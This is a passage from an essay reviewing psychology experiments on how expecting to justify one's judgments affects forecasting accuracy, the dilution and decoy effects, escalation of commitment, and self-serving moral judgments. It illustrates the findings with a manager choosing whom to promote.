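Patil and colleagues raise a problem with the comparison. In many of these experiments, including this one, people judged on process expected an interview, while people judged on results got a money bonus for good answers and no chance to speak to anyone. An interview suggests much more strongly than a bonus that the researcher takes a person's reasoning seriously. The two groups also knew different things about the audience. People judged on results heard that the researchers would compare their answers with a statistical model's predictions, so they knew the standard but not the answers it would give. People judged on process usually knew neither. Any of these differences could explain the result.

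The benefit also depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people made predictions from several cues. Process accountability led to better judgments when each cue counted separately, as when every year of experience adds the same amount to a candidate's expected performance. It had no such advantage when the meaning of one cue depended on another, as when experience helps only if the job involves coaching. De Langhe and colleagues argue that process accountability improves step-by-step analysis, which is less useful when people must judge a case as a whole.

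Even the benefit in simple tasks may be unreliable. Hoffmann and colleagues reported a null result in the title of their 2017 paper, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*. Sluga notes that this literature has almost no independent replications, so it's hard to say how often the advantage of process accountability would reappear.

### Ten months of forecasting

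Most of these experiments lasted a single session and used tasks with stable rules. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) studied 1,850 people in a forecasting tournament that ran from August 2014 to June 2015. The forecasters could answer up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory by the end of the year, and update their forecasts until each question closed.

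Everyone in the main experiment took a 90-minute course in good forecasting habits, such as looking up how often similar events have happened before. The researchers then randomly assigned people to be judged on outcome, on process, or equally on both (hybrid accountability). Half of the process score came from measurable habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often. For the other half, trained forecasters rated the written justifications without seeing the writer's identity or probability estimate.

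Participants therefore did not know the raters' views on any particular question, but they largely knew the raters' views on method. Everybody had taken the same course, and people judged on process also received examples of highly rated justifications. This setup was much closer to a workplace with a checklist than the usual laboratory experiment is.

Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score. For a question with two possible answers, it equals 2(1 − p)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5. Forecasters can't improve their expected score by misreporting what they think, so being judged on it gives them no reason to hedge or to match an evaluator's opinion. Someone who believes an event is 75% likely expects a score of 0.375 if she says so, and 0.5 if she says 50% or 100%.

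The first column of results gives the average score of each group's pooled forecasts, where lower is better. The second gives how often readers of a justification changed their own forecast because of it.

| Judged on | Brier score | Readers persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |

The difference in accuracy between process and outcome accountability is fairly small. If every question had two possible answers and the forecasts were always equally confident, it would be like giving the right answer a probability of 59% rather than 63%. The evidence was weaker for individual forecasters. Those judged on process had slightly worse Brier scores, but a simpler measure of distance from the truth showed no reliable difference. Individuals judged on both process and outcome did about as well as those judged on outcome alone.

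Chang and colleagues expected process accountability to help at first, because standard practices protect beginners from common mistakes, and to hold people back later. Only the second prediction held for individuals. The process and outcome groups were about equally accurate on early questions, and the outcome group was more accurate on later ones. Their explanation is that people judged on results could try things out and keep what worked, while people judged on process had to keep checking their thinking against the guidelines.

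Differences in feedback could also explain the growing gap. Forecasters judged on outcome received accuracy scores about three times a month. Those judged on process could see how each question turned out, but got a full breakdown of their own accuracy only after the season ended. The outcome group may have improved faster because it had better information about its mistakes, and giving both groups the same feedback would have tested this. Dropout is a smaller concern. Among forecasters who worked alone, 86% of the outcome group and 78% of the process group stayed to the end.

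The tournament's evidence on accountability itself is weaker still. A separate group with no accountability scored 0.411, much worse than a comparable outcome group's 0.282, but Chang and colleagues warn that the groups were not well matched. The unaccountable forecasters had no training, though training made no reliable difference in a separate comparison. They also received no feedback, which might explain much of the gap.

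Conditions here favored outcome accountability. There were more than a hundred questions with clear answers, and the organizers chose the questions and the scoring rule. Without such controls, people can manipulate their results. Tetlock and Mellers describe division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose every year. The managers shifted the timing of shipments to produce steady growth, at a cost to the company. An analyst judged on accuracy could similarly fill her record with easy predictions. The manager choosing between Priya and Tom makes one decision and gets one noisy result, so she has little to learn from. Judging her method makes more sense, provided the approved method suits the job. Sluga notes that people judged on outcome have done better when it doesn't.

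Hybrid accountability looks like a reasonable compromise in the tournament because it lost little accuracy and kept most of the persuasiveness. Readers who changed their forecasts after reading a justification moved closer to the truth 85% of the time, and by about the same amount whichever group had written it. But the people judged on process, who persuaded readers most often, had the least accurate pooled forecasts of the three groups.

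## Experiments in which having to justify a judgment made it worse

Tetlock and Boettger expected accountability to make judgments worse when people have one useful fact and a lot of irrelevant information, and they designed an experiment to test this. Before seeing any evidence, the accountable participants learned that they would have to justify their judgments, and nobody told them what the researchers thought. Both were also true in the studies where accountability had reduced error.

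### Irrelevant facts about a student called Robert

In the experiment, 160 undergraduates predicted the grade point average of a student called Robert. Some read only how many hours a week he studied, which was either 31 or 3. Others also read details such as that he was cheerful, played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, and had never dated anyone for more than two months. In a pretest, at least 80% of students had rated each of these details as worthless for predicting grades, and a further check found that they didn't become informative when read together. The experimenter told participants that they might not find the information useful, and that if they had nothing to base a prediction on, they should predict the Berkeley average of about 3.0.

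Half of the participants expected a taped interview about the kinds of information people use to form impressions of others. The other half heard that not even the experimenter would know their answers.

Everyone also judged how likely a therapy patient called David was to be a child abuser, on a scale from 1 to 11, where 6 meant no more or less likely than anyone else. The relevant facts were either that he had violent sexual fantasies and a serious drinking problem, or that he wanted to adopt a second child and volunteered at a school. The irrelevant facts included his IQ of 110 and a back injury from skiing.

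The table gives the average distance of the predictions from the midpoint (3.0 for Robert and 6 for David). A larger number means a more extreme prediction.

| Facts provided | Robert, not accountable | Robert, accountable | David, not accountable | David, accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts only | 0.58 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| Irrelevant facts added | 0.32 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
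| Opposing facts added | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Supporting facts added | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |

Irrelevant facts made both groups' predictions less extreme, which psychologists call the dilution effect, and accountability made this effect much larger. When told that Robert studied 31 hours a week, the unaccountable group predicted grades of roughly 3.6, which fell to 3.3 when they also read about his tennis and cheerfulness. The accountable group's prediction fell from 3.6 to 3.1, so they predicted nearly average grades for an exceptionally hard-working student. The irrelevant facts moved the accountable group's predictions 82% of the way to the midpoint in both tasks, compared with 45% (Robert) and 38% (David) for the unaccountable group.

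The experiment had only 10 people in each of its 16 conditions. The figures above combine the favorable and unfavorable versions of each story, so each is based on 20 people. The extra dilution under accountability was statistically significant in both tasks, though not by a wide margin, and the estimates of its size are imprecise.

### More thought without better discrimination

Caution alone does not explain these results, because people who were merely playing it safe when they expected questions would have moved toward the midpoint whichever facts they read. Accountable people who read only the relevant facts made predictions at least as extreme as everyone else's. Those who read additional relevant facts, such as that David had no friends and that his stepfather had sexually assaulted him, made predictions further from the midpoint than unaccountable people who read the same facts (3.65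 against 2.65). For Robert, this difference was small.

Accountable people seem to have made more use of whatever facts they were given. Their notes on Robert scored 2.10 for integrative complexity when the added facts were irrelevant and 2.25 when they conflicted with his study habits. They apparently gave an irrelevant fact, such as his tennis, about as much thought as an opposing one, such as his boredom with his courses. The two kinds of facts also had nearly the same effect on their predictions, which were 0.11 from the average with irrelevant facts and 0.08 with opposing ones. For David, unaccountable people distinguished sharply between irrelevant facts (1.45) and opposing facts (0.15), while accountable people hardly did (0.45 and 0.25).

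The notes give some idea of how this happened. One participant took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. Another decided that his cheerfulness meant he was superficial. A third thought that playing sports showed high energy, which would help. Each inference is plausible, and someone preparing for an interview might be pleased to have made it, but together they obscure the one useful fact.

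If complexity of thought fully explained the link between accountability and moderate predictions, adjusting for it statistically should remove the link. Among people who received irrelevant facts, the adjustment weakened the correlation from −.36 to −.21 for Robert and from −.35 to −.23 for David. Neither adjusted correlation was statistically significant, but with 40 people that is weak evidence that the link disappeared, and Tetlock and Boettger call the correlations "still fairly substantial". After a similar adjustment, the extra dilution under accountability remained significant for Robert and fell just short of significance for David (p = .08). Complexity therefore probably explains part of the effect, though here too some people may have decided first and written notes to match.

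These results make it harder to treat integrative complexity as a sign of good judgment. More complex thought went with less overconfidence in Tetlock and Kim's experiment, but here it went with too little confidence in a good clue.

### Is dilution always a mistake?

Tetlock and Boettger themselves doubted it. People don't usually mention irrelevant things in ordinary conversation, so a participant who reads that Robert is cheerful may reasonably suppose that the researcher included this for a reason. A participant who expects to be interviewed about the information she used has even more reason to use it. On this reading, accountable people were partly conforming to how they thought the researcher wanted them to judge, although they didn't know what the researcher thought of Robert.

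Tetlock and Boettger thought that presenting the facts less conversationally could separate this explanation from a real failure of reasoning. They also expected dilution to disappear if nobody could connect the extra facts with Robert, as with facts about methane storms on Jupiter. When people estimate what is in a bag of marbles, however, the right answer is well defined and dilution is clearly an error.

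There was no right answer for Robert's grades. The researchers treated it as a mistake whenever irrelevant facts made predictions less extreme, but they didn't know how well hours of study predict grades. If the connection is weak, everyone who read only about his studying made too extreme a prediction, and the accountable group's 3.1 may have been closer to the truth than 3.6. Their reasoning would still have been bad, because they moderated their prediction in response to irrelevant facts.

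If personnel has included Priya's hobbies and a remark about her handwriting in the file, the manager choosing between Priya and Tom may read meaning into them because she expects to have to justify her choice at Friday's meeting. Removing such details before the manager reads the file looks safer than trusting her to ignore them.

### Choosing what is easy to defend

Accountable people also have a reason to choose the option with the best argument for it, which may not be the best option. Simonson studied this in *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989) by asking students to choose between products. One beer cost $1.90 for a six-pack and had a quality rating of 65, while another cost $2.80 and was rated 75. Some students also saw a third beer that was rated 75 but cost $3.10. Hardly anyone should want the third beer, since the $2.80 beer is just as good and cheaper. Adding it shouldn't affect the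 choice between the other two, but it makes people more likely to choose the $2.80 beer. Psychologists call this the attraction effect or decoy effect, and they call the third option the decoy.

Simonson gave 372 marketing students a series of such choices. He promised some of them total confidentiality. He had the others put their names on the questionnaire and told them that the class would evaluate their decisions and might ask for justifications. Of these accountable students, 87% chose the $2.80 beer when the decoy made it look good, but only 53% did when the decoy favored the cheaper beer, a gap of 34 percentage points. Among the students promised confidentiality, the gap was only 10 points (67% and 57%). Across the two beers and two cars he tested, accountability increased the gap by an average of about 17 points.

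Simonson also estimated a model that accounted for how much each student cared about the products' features. Its coefficients imply that having a decoy multiplied a product's odds of being chosen over a given rival by about 3.2 among students whose choices were confidential and 5.0 among accountable students.

Simonson's explanation depends on the audience's views being unknown. A student who says that quality matters more than price may be talking to people who disagree. Saying that one beer matches another in quality and costs less is safe whatever the class thinks, because it is a fact. If he is right, not knowing the audience's views would make a bad reason more attractive. He expected people who knew their evaluator's tastes to rely on the decoy less, but he didn't test this.

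His accountable students also seem to have guessed at their audience's tastes. They were no more likely than the others to choose the cheap beer when a decoy favored it (44% against 42%), probably because they thought picking the better beer would look good.

The results for middle options were less clear. People are more likely to choose a product when it falls between two others, a tendency Simonson called the compromise effect. In a pilot study with 147 students, accountability made this effect stronger. In the main study the compromise effect was large, but accountability added only 2.6 percentage points, which could easily have been chance. Accountability did strengthen the effect among students at Simonson's own university, who took the prospect of being evaluated more seriously. That may explain the difference, but he examined this subgroup only after seeing the weak main result.

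Choosing a middle option may have both benefits and drawbacks for someone who has to explain the choice. Simonson asked another 100 students to predict how the class would react to particular choices. They expected a middle option to attract less criticism but to be no easier to justify, and some described people who habitually choose the middle as "wishy washy" or settling for mediocrity.

Careful thought didn't protect people from either effect. Simonson had 21 graduate students think aloud while they chose, and 71% of the explanations that ended in a middle option were longer than the typical one, compared with 32% of the others. One student had rated distance as far more important than variety and was about to choose the nearest supermarket. The student then switched to a more distant one after noticing that it was closer than the decoy and had more variety, even though the student hadn't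 been planning to choose the decoy.

### The same effect in a hiring decision

Connolly, Reb and Kausel (2013), in *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect*, used a choice more like the manager's. Business students acted as consultants and recommended one of three candidates for plant manager. One candidate had done better in the interview and another on a sample of work. The third was a decoy who matched one of these candidates on one score and was worse than that candidate on the other score. Other students chose one of three jobs for themselves, and the jobs had the same scores as the candidates. There were 242 students in all.

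Some of them expected to write an explanation for a graduate student to evaluate, and possibly to be interviewed about it. Others read a reminder that their choice might turn out badly and leave them wishing they had picked differently. This is how often each group chose the option that the decoy favored:

| Task | No instruction | Accountable | Reminded of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring a manager | 66% | 83% | 38% |
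| Choosing a job | 71% | 70% | 45% |

Without a decoy effect, these figures should be around 50%. Accountability didn't reduce the effect in either task. The apparent increase in the hiring task wasn't statistically reliable (p = .13), so it only weakly supports Simonson's finding that accountability strengthens the effect. The manipulation was also fairly weak, since only about half the accountable students said afterwards that they had expected to explain themselves.

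The written explanations fit Simonson's account. Among accountable students, 38% pointed out that the favored option beat the decoy, compared with 15% of those given no instruction. Of the 53 people who made this point, 52 chose the favored option. But the students wrote their explanations after choosing, and accountable students wrote much more, so they had more room to mention any given point.

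The effect of the reminder about regret suggests that people hold a reason to a higher standard when they have to convince themselves. Students who read it reported more concern with justifying the choice to themselves, and they didn't use the argument about the decoy unusually often. I would be wary of treating regret as a general cure, though. The students read that they might wish they had picked "one of the other" options, which invites them to look again at the option the decoy made look worse. A reminder that mentioned regret but not the alternatives would be a better test.

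In *Do the Right Thing*, account, research and creative staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability could lead them to favor information their constituencies would accept over the most accurate information. Tetlock and Mellers mention mutual fund managers who copy other managers because they think nobody can fire all of them.

Choosing what is easy to defend can also reduce an error. Simonson and Nye reported in *The Effect of Accountability on Susceptibility to Decision Errors* (1992) that accountable people were less prone to the sunk-cost error, continuing with something because of unrecoverable money already spent on it. Yet accountability left the decoy effect unchanged or increased it. A likely reason is that evaluators can easily criticize wasting more money on a hopeless project, but few would object to a choice because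 a decoy had influenced it.

### Standing by a failing decision

Someone who chose a failing project herself and has to face the people who warned her against it may see it differently. Escalation of commitment occurs when people put more into a failing course of action, particularly one they are responsible for. Staw's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976), the classic demonstration, compared people who had made the original investment decision with people who had taken it over from somebody else.

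In Fox and Staw's *The Trapped Administrator* (1979), business students played administrators whose policy was going badly. Some were told that their jobs were insecure and that the board had been skeptical of the policy from the start. These students were the most committed to it. They could have agreed with the board by dropping the policy, but that would have meant admitting that the board had been right about them when their jobs were already in doubt.

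This fits the 1989 audience experiment, in which people who had taken a stand used their thoughts to bolster it. In escalation studies, people commit money as well as state a view. These studies give less direct evidence of rationalization, however, because a student who invests more may be inventing excuses for the original decision, may honestly think the project needs another year, or may be gambling on a recovery because she would lose the job anyway if the project failed. Fox and Staw's two pressures raise the stakes as well as the need to explain, so their result can't be attributed to accountability alone.

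People in real organizations have many chances to make such excuses. Tetlock and Mellers describe analysts who, when judged on their results, defend a failed forecast as fundamentally right and "just off on timing". An outsider may need years to show that the defense is wrong.

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways to reduce people's commitment to a losing course. People committed less when they expected to be judged on how they decided, but tended to commit more when they expected to be judged on the outcome. This may be because people judged on results need the project to succeed, whereas people judged on method can point out that a sensible decision sometimes turns out badly. Making bad outcomes less threatening also reduced commitment, as did setting minimum targets in advance that would trigger a change of policy if missed.

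The finding about accountability has not held up well. In *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021) originally wanted to see what happens when people answer for both process and outcome. They kept their materials and procedure as close to Simonson and Staw's as they could, and neither kind of accountability had any effect. A second experiment, with more participants and a stronger manipulation than the original, also found no effect. I would put much more weight on these two experiments than on Simonson and Staw's.

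Staw's original effect has also replicated inconsistently. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support. If people don't reliably escalate in these tasks, it is hard to test whether accountability makes them stop. People do sometimes defend failing decisions, but a short role-play in which nobody has lost anything real may not be a good way to produce that behavior.

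Dunegan tested some of the proposed remedies in a working organization and found conditional support for having somebody other than the original decision-maker judge whether to continue. Reducing the risk of failure didn't help, which seems inconsistent with Simonson and Staw's finding that making outcomes less threatening did. Handing over the decision could help because the new person has no earlier choice to defend. For the manager, that would mean asking a colleague to review Priya's first six months as team leader.

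### When audiences disagree

So far the manager has answered to one director. Suppose she must now explain her choice to both the director, who wants Tom, and the head of personnel, who wants Priya. Knowing their views doesn't give her an easy answer, because agreeing with one means disappointing the other.

In *Coping with accountability cross-pressures*, Green, Visser and Tetlock contrast low-effort ways of evading this kind of conflict, such as passing the decision to a committee or putting it off until next quarter, with a high-effort search for a complex compromise. To find such a compromise, she would have to work out what worries each of the two and look for an arrangement that deals with both concerns.

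The manager also can't simply agree with an audience whose views she doesn't know, but she can still hope that a good enough argument will satisfy everyone. Avoiding an answer should appeal to her more when she faces two opposed audiences, because she can be fairly sure that any clear answer will annoy somebody.

Most experiments on accountability gave people little opportunity to avoid a decision. Participants had to mark a number on a scale or choose a beer, and could escape only by leaving, as a disproportionate number of Ploger's accountable students did. Managers, by contrast, can usually find a reason to wait. These experiments may therefore overstate how often the pressure to justify a decision makes people think about it, since some of those who thought hard in the laboratory would have put off the decision at work.

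It can be hard to tell whether someone is evading a decision or using good judgment. Waiting is sensible if the sales figures arrive next week, and passing the decision to someone else is fair if the manager is Tom's old friend. The difference depends on whether the delay will bring information that could change the decision, and whether the new decision-maker is better placed to make it.

Compromises have a similar problem. The manager could think of making Priya and Tom joint team leaders in ten seconds, and it would spare her an argument with either superior. She could also give Priya the job and put Tom in charge of the trainees, because the director's real worry is coaching and the head of personnel's is sales. Both plans are compromises, but only the second requires her to know why the two superiors disagree.

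## Experiments on blame, self-interest and other moral judgments

Unlike the students who predicted Robert's grades, the manager has a stake in her judgment. Priya may be her friend, Tom may have embarrassed her in a meeting, and one of them may be willing to take over the part of her job she dislikes. More accurate predictions about strangers don't show that accountability helps when the judge has a stake, because someone in that position can use the extra thought to find better excuses.

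An experiment on this could show any of three results: irrelevant emotions influence the manager less, she favors herself less, or her moral verdicts are more correct. Suppose she has spent the morning arguing with her landlord. If expecting Friday's questions keeps her anger from affecting how she reads a complaint about Tom, that is the first result. If it makes her give less weight to how convenient Priya's promotion would be, that is the second. The third would be promoting the person who ought to have the job, and the first two could occur without it.

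Researchers can test for the first two results without deciding who deserves what. They randomly vary something that should make no difference, such as whether people have just watched an upsetting film, and see whether the judgments change. To test for the third, they need a standard of what is right, and moral judgments have no answer key like the one for the personality test. Tetlock and Mellers note that observers sometimes can't agree on whether accountability has helped, because their views depend so much on their sympathies. One of their examples is how to hold managers accountable for making decisions that are neutral on race and gender.

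Impartial reasoning can also be badly wrong. A judge who gives every defendant the maximum sentence is unaffected by his moods and by bribes.

### Anger carried over from something else

Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock (1998), in *Sober Second Thought*, showed people either a video clip meant to make them angry or an emotionally neutral one. In what seemed to be a separate study, they then judged how responsible the defendants in fictional injury cases were and how much punishment the defendants deserved. Some participants were anonymous, and others expected to justify their judgments to someone whose views they didn't know.

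Anger led people to use fewer of the facts in a case, and it carried over into their judgments of blame and punishment. Accountability led people to use more of the facts and reduced the carryover, though it didn't necessarily eliminate it. The pattern held across four cases that differed in who was harmed, how severely and how intentionally.

Accountable people's greater use of the facts counts against the idea that they simply chose middling punishments to be safe, which would also have weakened the link between anger and punishment. Unlike Robert's tennis, a fact such as whether a defendant meant to cause harm clearly matters to how much blame he deserves.

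This is good evidence for the first result, that accountability reduces the influence of an irrelevant emotion, but it doesn't show that accountable people chose the right punishments. Participants who watched the neutral clip may have been too lenient, in which case bringing angry participants closer to them would have made the verdicts worse.

### Grading one's own essay

Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues (2002), in *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement*, asked students to write a one-page essay on whether the United States should explore Mars (Saturn in the later experiments), and then to grade it on five criteria, such as logic and style. Between writing and grading, some students learned that they would have to defend their grades to a stranger, but not whether the stranger would like the essay. Other students learned that their grades would be anonymous.

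Accountable students gave themselves lower grades in all four experiments, which had 77, 82, 150 and 115 participants. The effect varied a lot in size. In the first experiment it was half a point on a nine-point scale and barely reached statistical significance. In the second it was 1.7 points on an 11-point scale, the difference between a little above a B plus and a little below a B. Accountability lowered grades whether Chris was a prize-winning doctoral student or still in high school.

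The third experiment added students who had to defend their grades to Chris in writing but would remain anonymous. Their grades averaged 7.94, which was not reliably different from the 8.27 average of students who didn't have to defend theirs. Students who would defend their grades under their own names averaged 7.21. Giving reasons therefore seems to have had little effect on the grades unless the reader knew who had written them. Some of the anonymous students may not have taken this requirement seriously, since only 28 of 49 said afterwards that they would have to justify their grades, compared with 40 of 45 of the named students. Adjusting for this statistically didn't remove the differences in grades.

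In the fourth experiment, some students heard that Chris was very judgmental and others that Chris was not judgmental at all. Accountable students who expected a judgmental Chris averaged 6.37, about a C plus. Those who expected a nonjudgmental Chris averaged 7.78, almost the same as the overall average for unaccountable students. Sedikides and colleagues think that people who expect to be evaluated dwell on their weaknesses, and a follow-up experiment, *How does accountability reduce self-enhancement?*, supports this.

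However, people can also guess part of an audience's view from its reputation for harshness. A student who gives herself a C plus because a severe critic will read her essay may be doing much the same as the students who sounded more conservative for a conservative partner. In this experiment, the audience whose opinion was easiest to guess had the largest effect.

Nobody else graded the essays, so the lower grades can't be checked for accuracy. A student who gave herself a B for an essay that deserved an A would have become more modest but less accurate. Sedikides and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't tell whether students privately thought less of their essays or just didn't want to seem boastful.

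### Risking other people's money

In *Masters of the universe*, Pitesa and Thau (2013) studied decisions in which people could profit by exposing others to losses. According to Big Think, one of their three experiments involved 104 students who expected to work in groups of six. While waiting for the others, each student decided how much of the other members' money (€5 each) to invest. The invested money had a 50% chance of doubling and a 50% chance of being lost. The student's own €5 was safe, and they would receive 20% of any profit as a fee.

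This is an unusually clean measure of self-interest. If the fee comes out of the teammates' profit, each euro invested gives them an even chance of gaining 80 cents or losing a euro, an average loss of 10 cents. The investor gains those 10 cents on average and can't lose anything. The teammates therefore had no financial reason to want any of their money invested, unless they enjoyed gambling.

Some students heard that they would be in charge of the group, which was meant to make them feel powerful. Of these students, those who expected to be judged on results invested an average of €14.62, while those who expected to explain to their teammates how they had decided invested €5.08. These investments would earn them an average of about €1.46 and €0.51, respectively, at their teammates' expense. An online experiment with 63 lawyers gave similar results.

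This comparison is between two kinds of accountability, so it can't show how much students would have invested if they had been accountable to nobody. *Leader power and self-serving behavior* (2012) reports three studies that compared accountable people with unaccountable ones. Powerful people who were accountable acted less self-servingly than those who weren't, and accountability made less difference to people with little power.

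The students could also guess their audience's views. No teammate had stated an opinion, but the students could assume that teammates wouldn't want to lose money so that someone else could earn a fee. Explaining a decision to the people it may harm is therefore close to facing an audience whose views are known. Conforming to such an audience can be what fairness requires, but only if the people who may lose out are the ones asking the questions. If the manager has to explain her choice to a director who also profits from it, the same motive to conform will work against Tom.

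### Judging people whose wrongdoing helps us

The largest recent set of experiments had less encouraging results. In *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*, Lu, Miazek and Bocian (2025) studied people's tendency to think better of wrongdoers whose wrongdoing benefits them.

In the second study, participants did a typing task and heard that they had made nearly twice as many mistakes as another person. A fictitious "decider" then divided £1 in penalties between them. In the fair version, the participant lost 75p and the other person lost 25p. The unfair version reversed these amounts. Participants then rated the decider's moral character from 1 to 7. The later studies used stories about people such as a student who cheats in an exam or a politician who takes bribes, and varied whether the reader benefited.

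Accountable participants knew from the start that they would have to explain their ratings, and nobody told them what the researchers thought. The gap in the table is how much higher people rated the character of someone who had benefited them, averaged over all participants.

| Study | Participants | What accountable people expected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 967 | Giving written reasons | 0.20 |
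| 3 | 644 | A recorded interview | 0.37 |
| 4 | 628 | A recorded interview (everyone was accountable) | 0.39 |
| 5 | 641 | A recorded interview | 0.37 |

Accountability didn't reliably reduce the gap in any of the three studies that included an unaccountable group. These comparisons are weaker than one would expect from such large samples. Based on the averages and spread in Study 3, a study of that size would have only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting the change if accountability completely eliminated a 0.37-point gap. The unaccountable group also expected, to some extent, to explain themselves. They averaged 4.61 on a 7-point scale of how strongly they expected it, compared with 5.50 in the accountable group.

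Study 4 is more informative, even though it had no unaccountable group. The gap among its accountable participants was as large as in the other studies, and telling half of them to justify their ratings by norms of justice made no reliable difference. This kind of accountability doesn't eliminate the bias, though it might reduce it somewhat.

Lu and colleagues suggest that people taking paid online surveys feel anonymous regardless of the instructions, and the participants' pay didn't depend on giving an explanation. That would fit the weak effect of anonymous justification on the essay grades. They also suggest that people don't notice the bias, so they defend their ratings sincerely. If so, more thought wouldn't help much. *The self-interest bias in moral character judgment persists* (Miazek and Bocian, 2025) reports six studies with 1,680 people, in which the bias didn't depend on how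 much mental capacity people had available.

Another possible reason is that the audience had little to object to. Each participant saw only one version of a story, so a mild rating of a cheat didn't look like favoritism. An inflated grade or a €14 gamble with other people's money is much easier to criticize.

An earlier result doesn't fit this explanation well. Bocian, Baryla and Wojciszke (2021), in *Moderators of the Liking Bias in Judgments of Moral Character*, studied the tendency to think that people we like are more moral. In an experiment with 376 people, this bias disappeared when participants had to justify their judgments, according to the abstract reprinted by Ethical Psychology. Yet an audience should find it about as hard to spot favoritism toward likable people as toward useful ones. Perhaps people find it easier to admit to themselves that they like somebody, or perhaps the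 smaller experiment overestimated the effect.

In Lu and colleagues' first study, a warning about self-interest bias stopped people from favoring a decider who had benefited them unfairly, but it didn't get them to condemn the unfairness. The study used the fair and unfair penalties but no accountability. People who got no warning rated the unfair decider who had benefited them above the fair one who hadn't (4.35 against 3.88). Those who first read about the bias and how to avoid it rated the two about the same (4.06 and 4.32, not a reliable difference). The researchers had predicted equal ratings and counted this as the removal of the bias. But people judging by fairness should have rated the fair decider clearly higher. In Study 5, where all the stories described wrongdoing, a similar warning didn't reliably reduce the bias.

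### Answers that are easier to defend than to justify morally

When a choice will hurt somebody, people who expect to have to justify it may prefer the option that draws the least blame. Tetlock and Boettger studied this in *Accountability Amplifies the Status Quo Effect When Change Creates Victims* (1994). Participants judged whether a drug that would help many patients and harm a few should be on the market. They were more reluctant to allow such a drug onto the market than to keep one already on sale, and accountability increased this reluctance. Accountable participants were also more inclined to delay the decision or pass it to someone else.

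It can be reasonable to treat the two cases differently, since patients may already depend on a drug that is on sale, but it is hard to see why expecting questions should strengthen that reason. A simpler explanation is that people who approve a new drug can expect complaints from the patients it injures, while patients whom a rejected drug would have saved usually never find out. Accountability to an unknown audience doesn't correct this imbalance if the decision-maker imagines only critics who can identify a victim.

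Adelberg and Batson (1978), in *Accountability and Helping*, found a similar problem when people had to distribute financial aid that couldn't cover everyone. Those who had to answer to either the funders or the applicants used the money less effectively because they tended to spread it too thinly. Suppose four students each need $500 to stay enrolled and the fund holds $1,000. Giving each of them $250 is easy to explain to all four, but all four drop out. Paying two of them in full keeps those two enrolled but means telling the others why they got nothing. The participants had a good idea of what each applicant wanted to hear, so the study isn't a pure test of an unknown audience, but it does show that a division can look impartial and help nobody.

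In *Resolving Ethical Dilemmas in Management* (Brief, Dukerich and Doran, 1991), people who had to answer to a superior whose values they knew tended to resolve the dilemmas in line with those values, and their own values made little difference. The conformity seen in the political experiments therefore extends to moral choices.

Some of this conformity may occur because people treat an experienced superior's opinion as evidence of what is right, rather than because they wish to please. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, asked 2,159 people to judge everyday disputes taken from an online forum. Some of them then saw what share of the forum's users agreed with them, and everyone judged the disputes again. Although nobody had to justify anything to those users, people who saw the shares changed their verdict or became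 less confident in 15.9% of cases, compared with 5.3% among people who saw no opinions. Experiments on audiences with known views therefore need a group that learns the audience's view without having to answer to it, or their results will overstate the effect of accountability.

### Critics who share a prejudice

Even an audience with unknown views may share its society's prejudices. Suppose the manager works in 1955 for a firm where almost everybody thinks that women with small children shouldn't run a team. She doesn't know which candidate the director prefers, so she prepares a careful answer to every question she can think of, including "Who will look after Priya's children?" It doesn't occur to her that someone might ask why she hasn't raised the same question about Tom.

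Accountability could even make her decision worse. If she doesn't share the prejudice but assumes the director probably does, Tom becomes the safer choice. Sedikides and colleagues cite a 1999 study of negotiations by Gelfand and Realo as showing that accountability makes people follow their culture's norms more closely. That study wasn't about prejudice, but a prejudice that nearly everyone shares works much like a norm. Tetlock and Mellers describe a related failure in organizations, where peer reviewers miss errors because their outlooks are too similar.

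The best reply is that people in prejudiced societies usually hold principles that conflict with their prejudices. Most of the manager's colleagues would probably agree that jobs should go to whoever will do them best, and that a rule should apply to everyone. They can overlook the conflict as long as nobody asks them for reasons. To defend choosing Tom to a stranger, the manager has to state something like a general rule, such as that parents of small children shouldn't lead teams. She may then remember that Tom has small children too. If she knew that the director shared the prejudice, she could say "You know how it is" without stating the rule.

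On this view, even a prejudiced audience can do some good if its views are unknown, as long as the manager is unsure whether it will accept a prejudiced reason. The reply is weakest when a prejudice is so widespread that she has no such doubt, or when people have built it into their idea of who is qualified. In those cases, not knowing whether the director prefers Priya or Tom makes no difference, because she knows the director will accept her reason.

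A more varied audience would make it harder for the manager to be so sure. In Beck's interview, which Government Executive (2017) also carried, Tetlock said that Congress and the courts should in principle prompt more complex thought by continually second-guessing the executive branch. He added that accountability can become so pluralistic that it causes "analysis paralysis". One more questioner from outside the firm might be enough for her, if that person is likely to ask about Tom's children too.

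## Reviews of the literature and studies of people at work

By the late 1990s, experiments had found that accountability reduced some errors, made others worse and had no effect on many. To explain these mixed results, Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, asked which ground rules make accountable people think harder, which biases the extra thought corrects, and whether accountability changes how people think or only what they say. Much of the later advice about accountability comes from their answers.

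### What the audience has to be like

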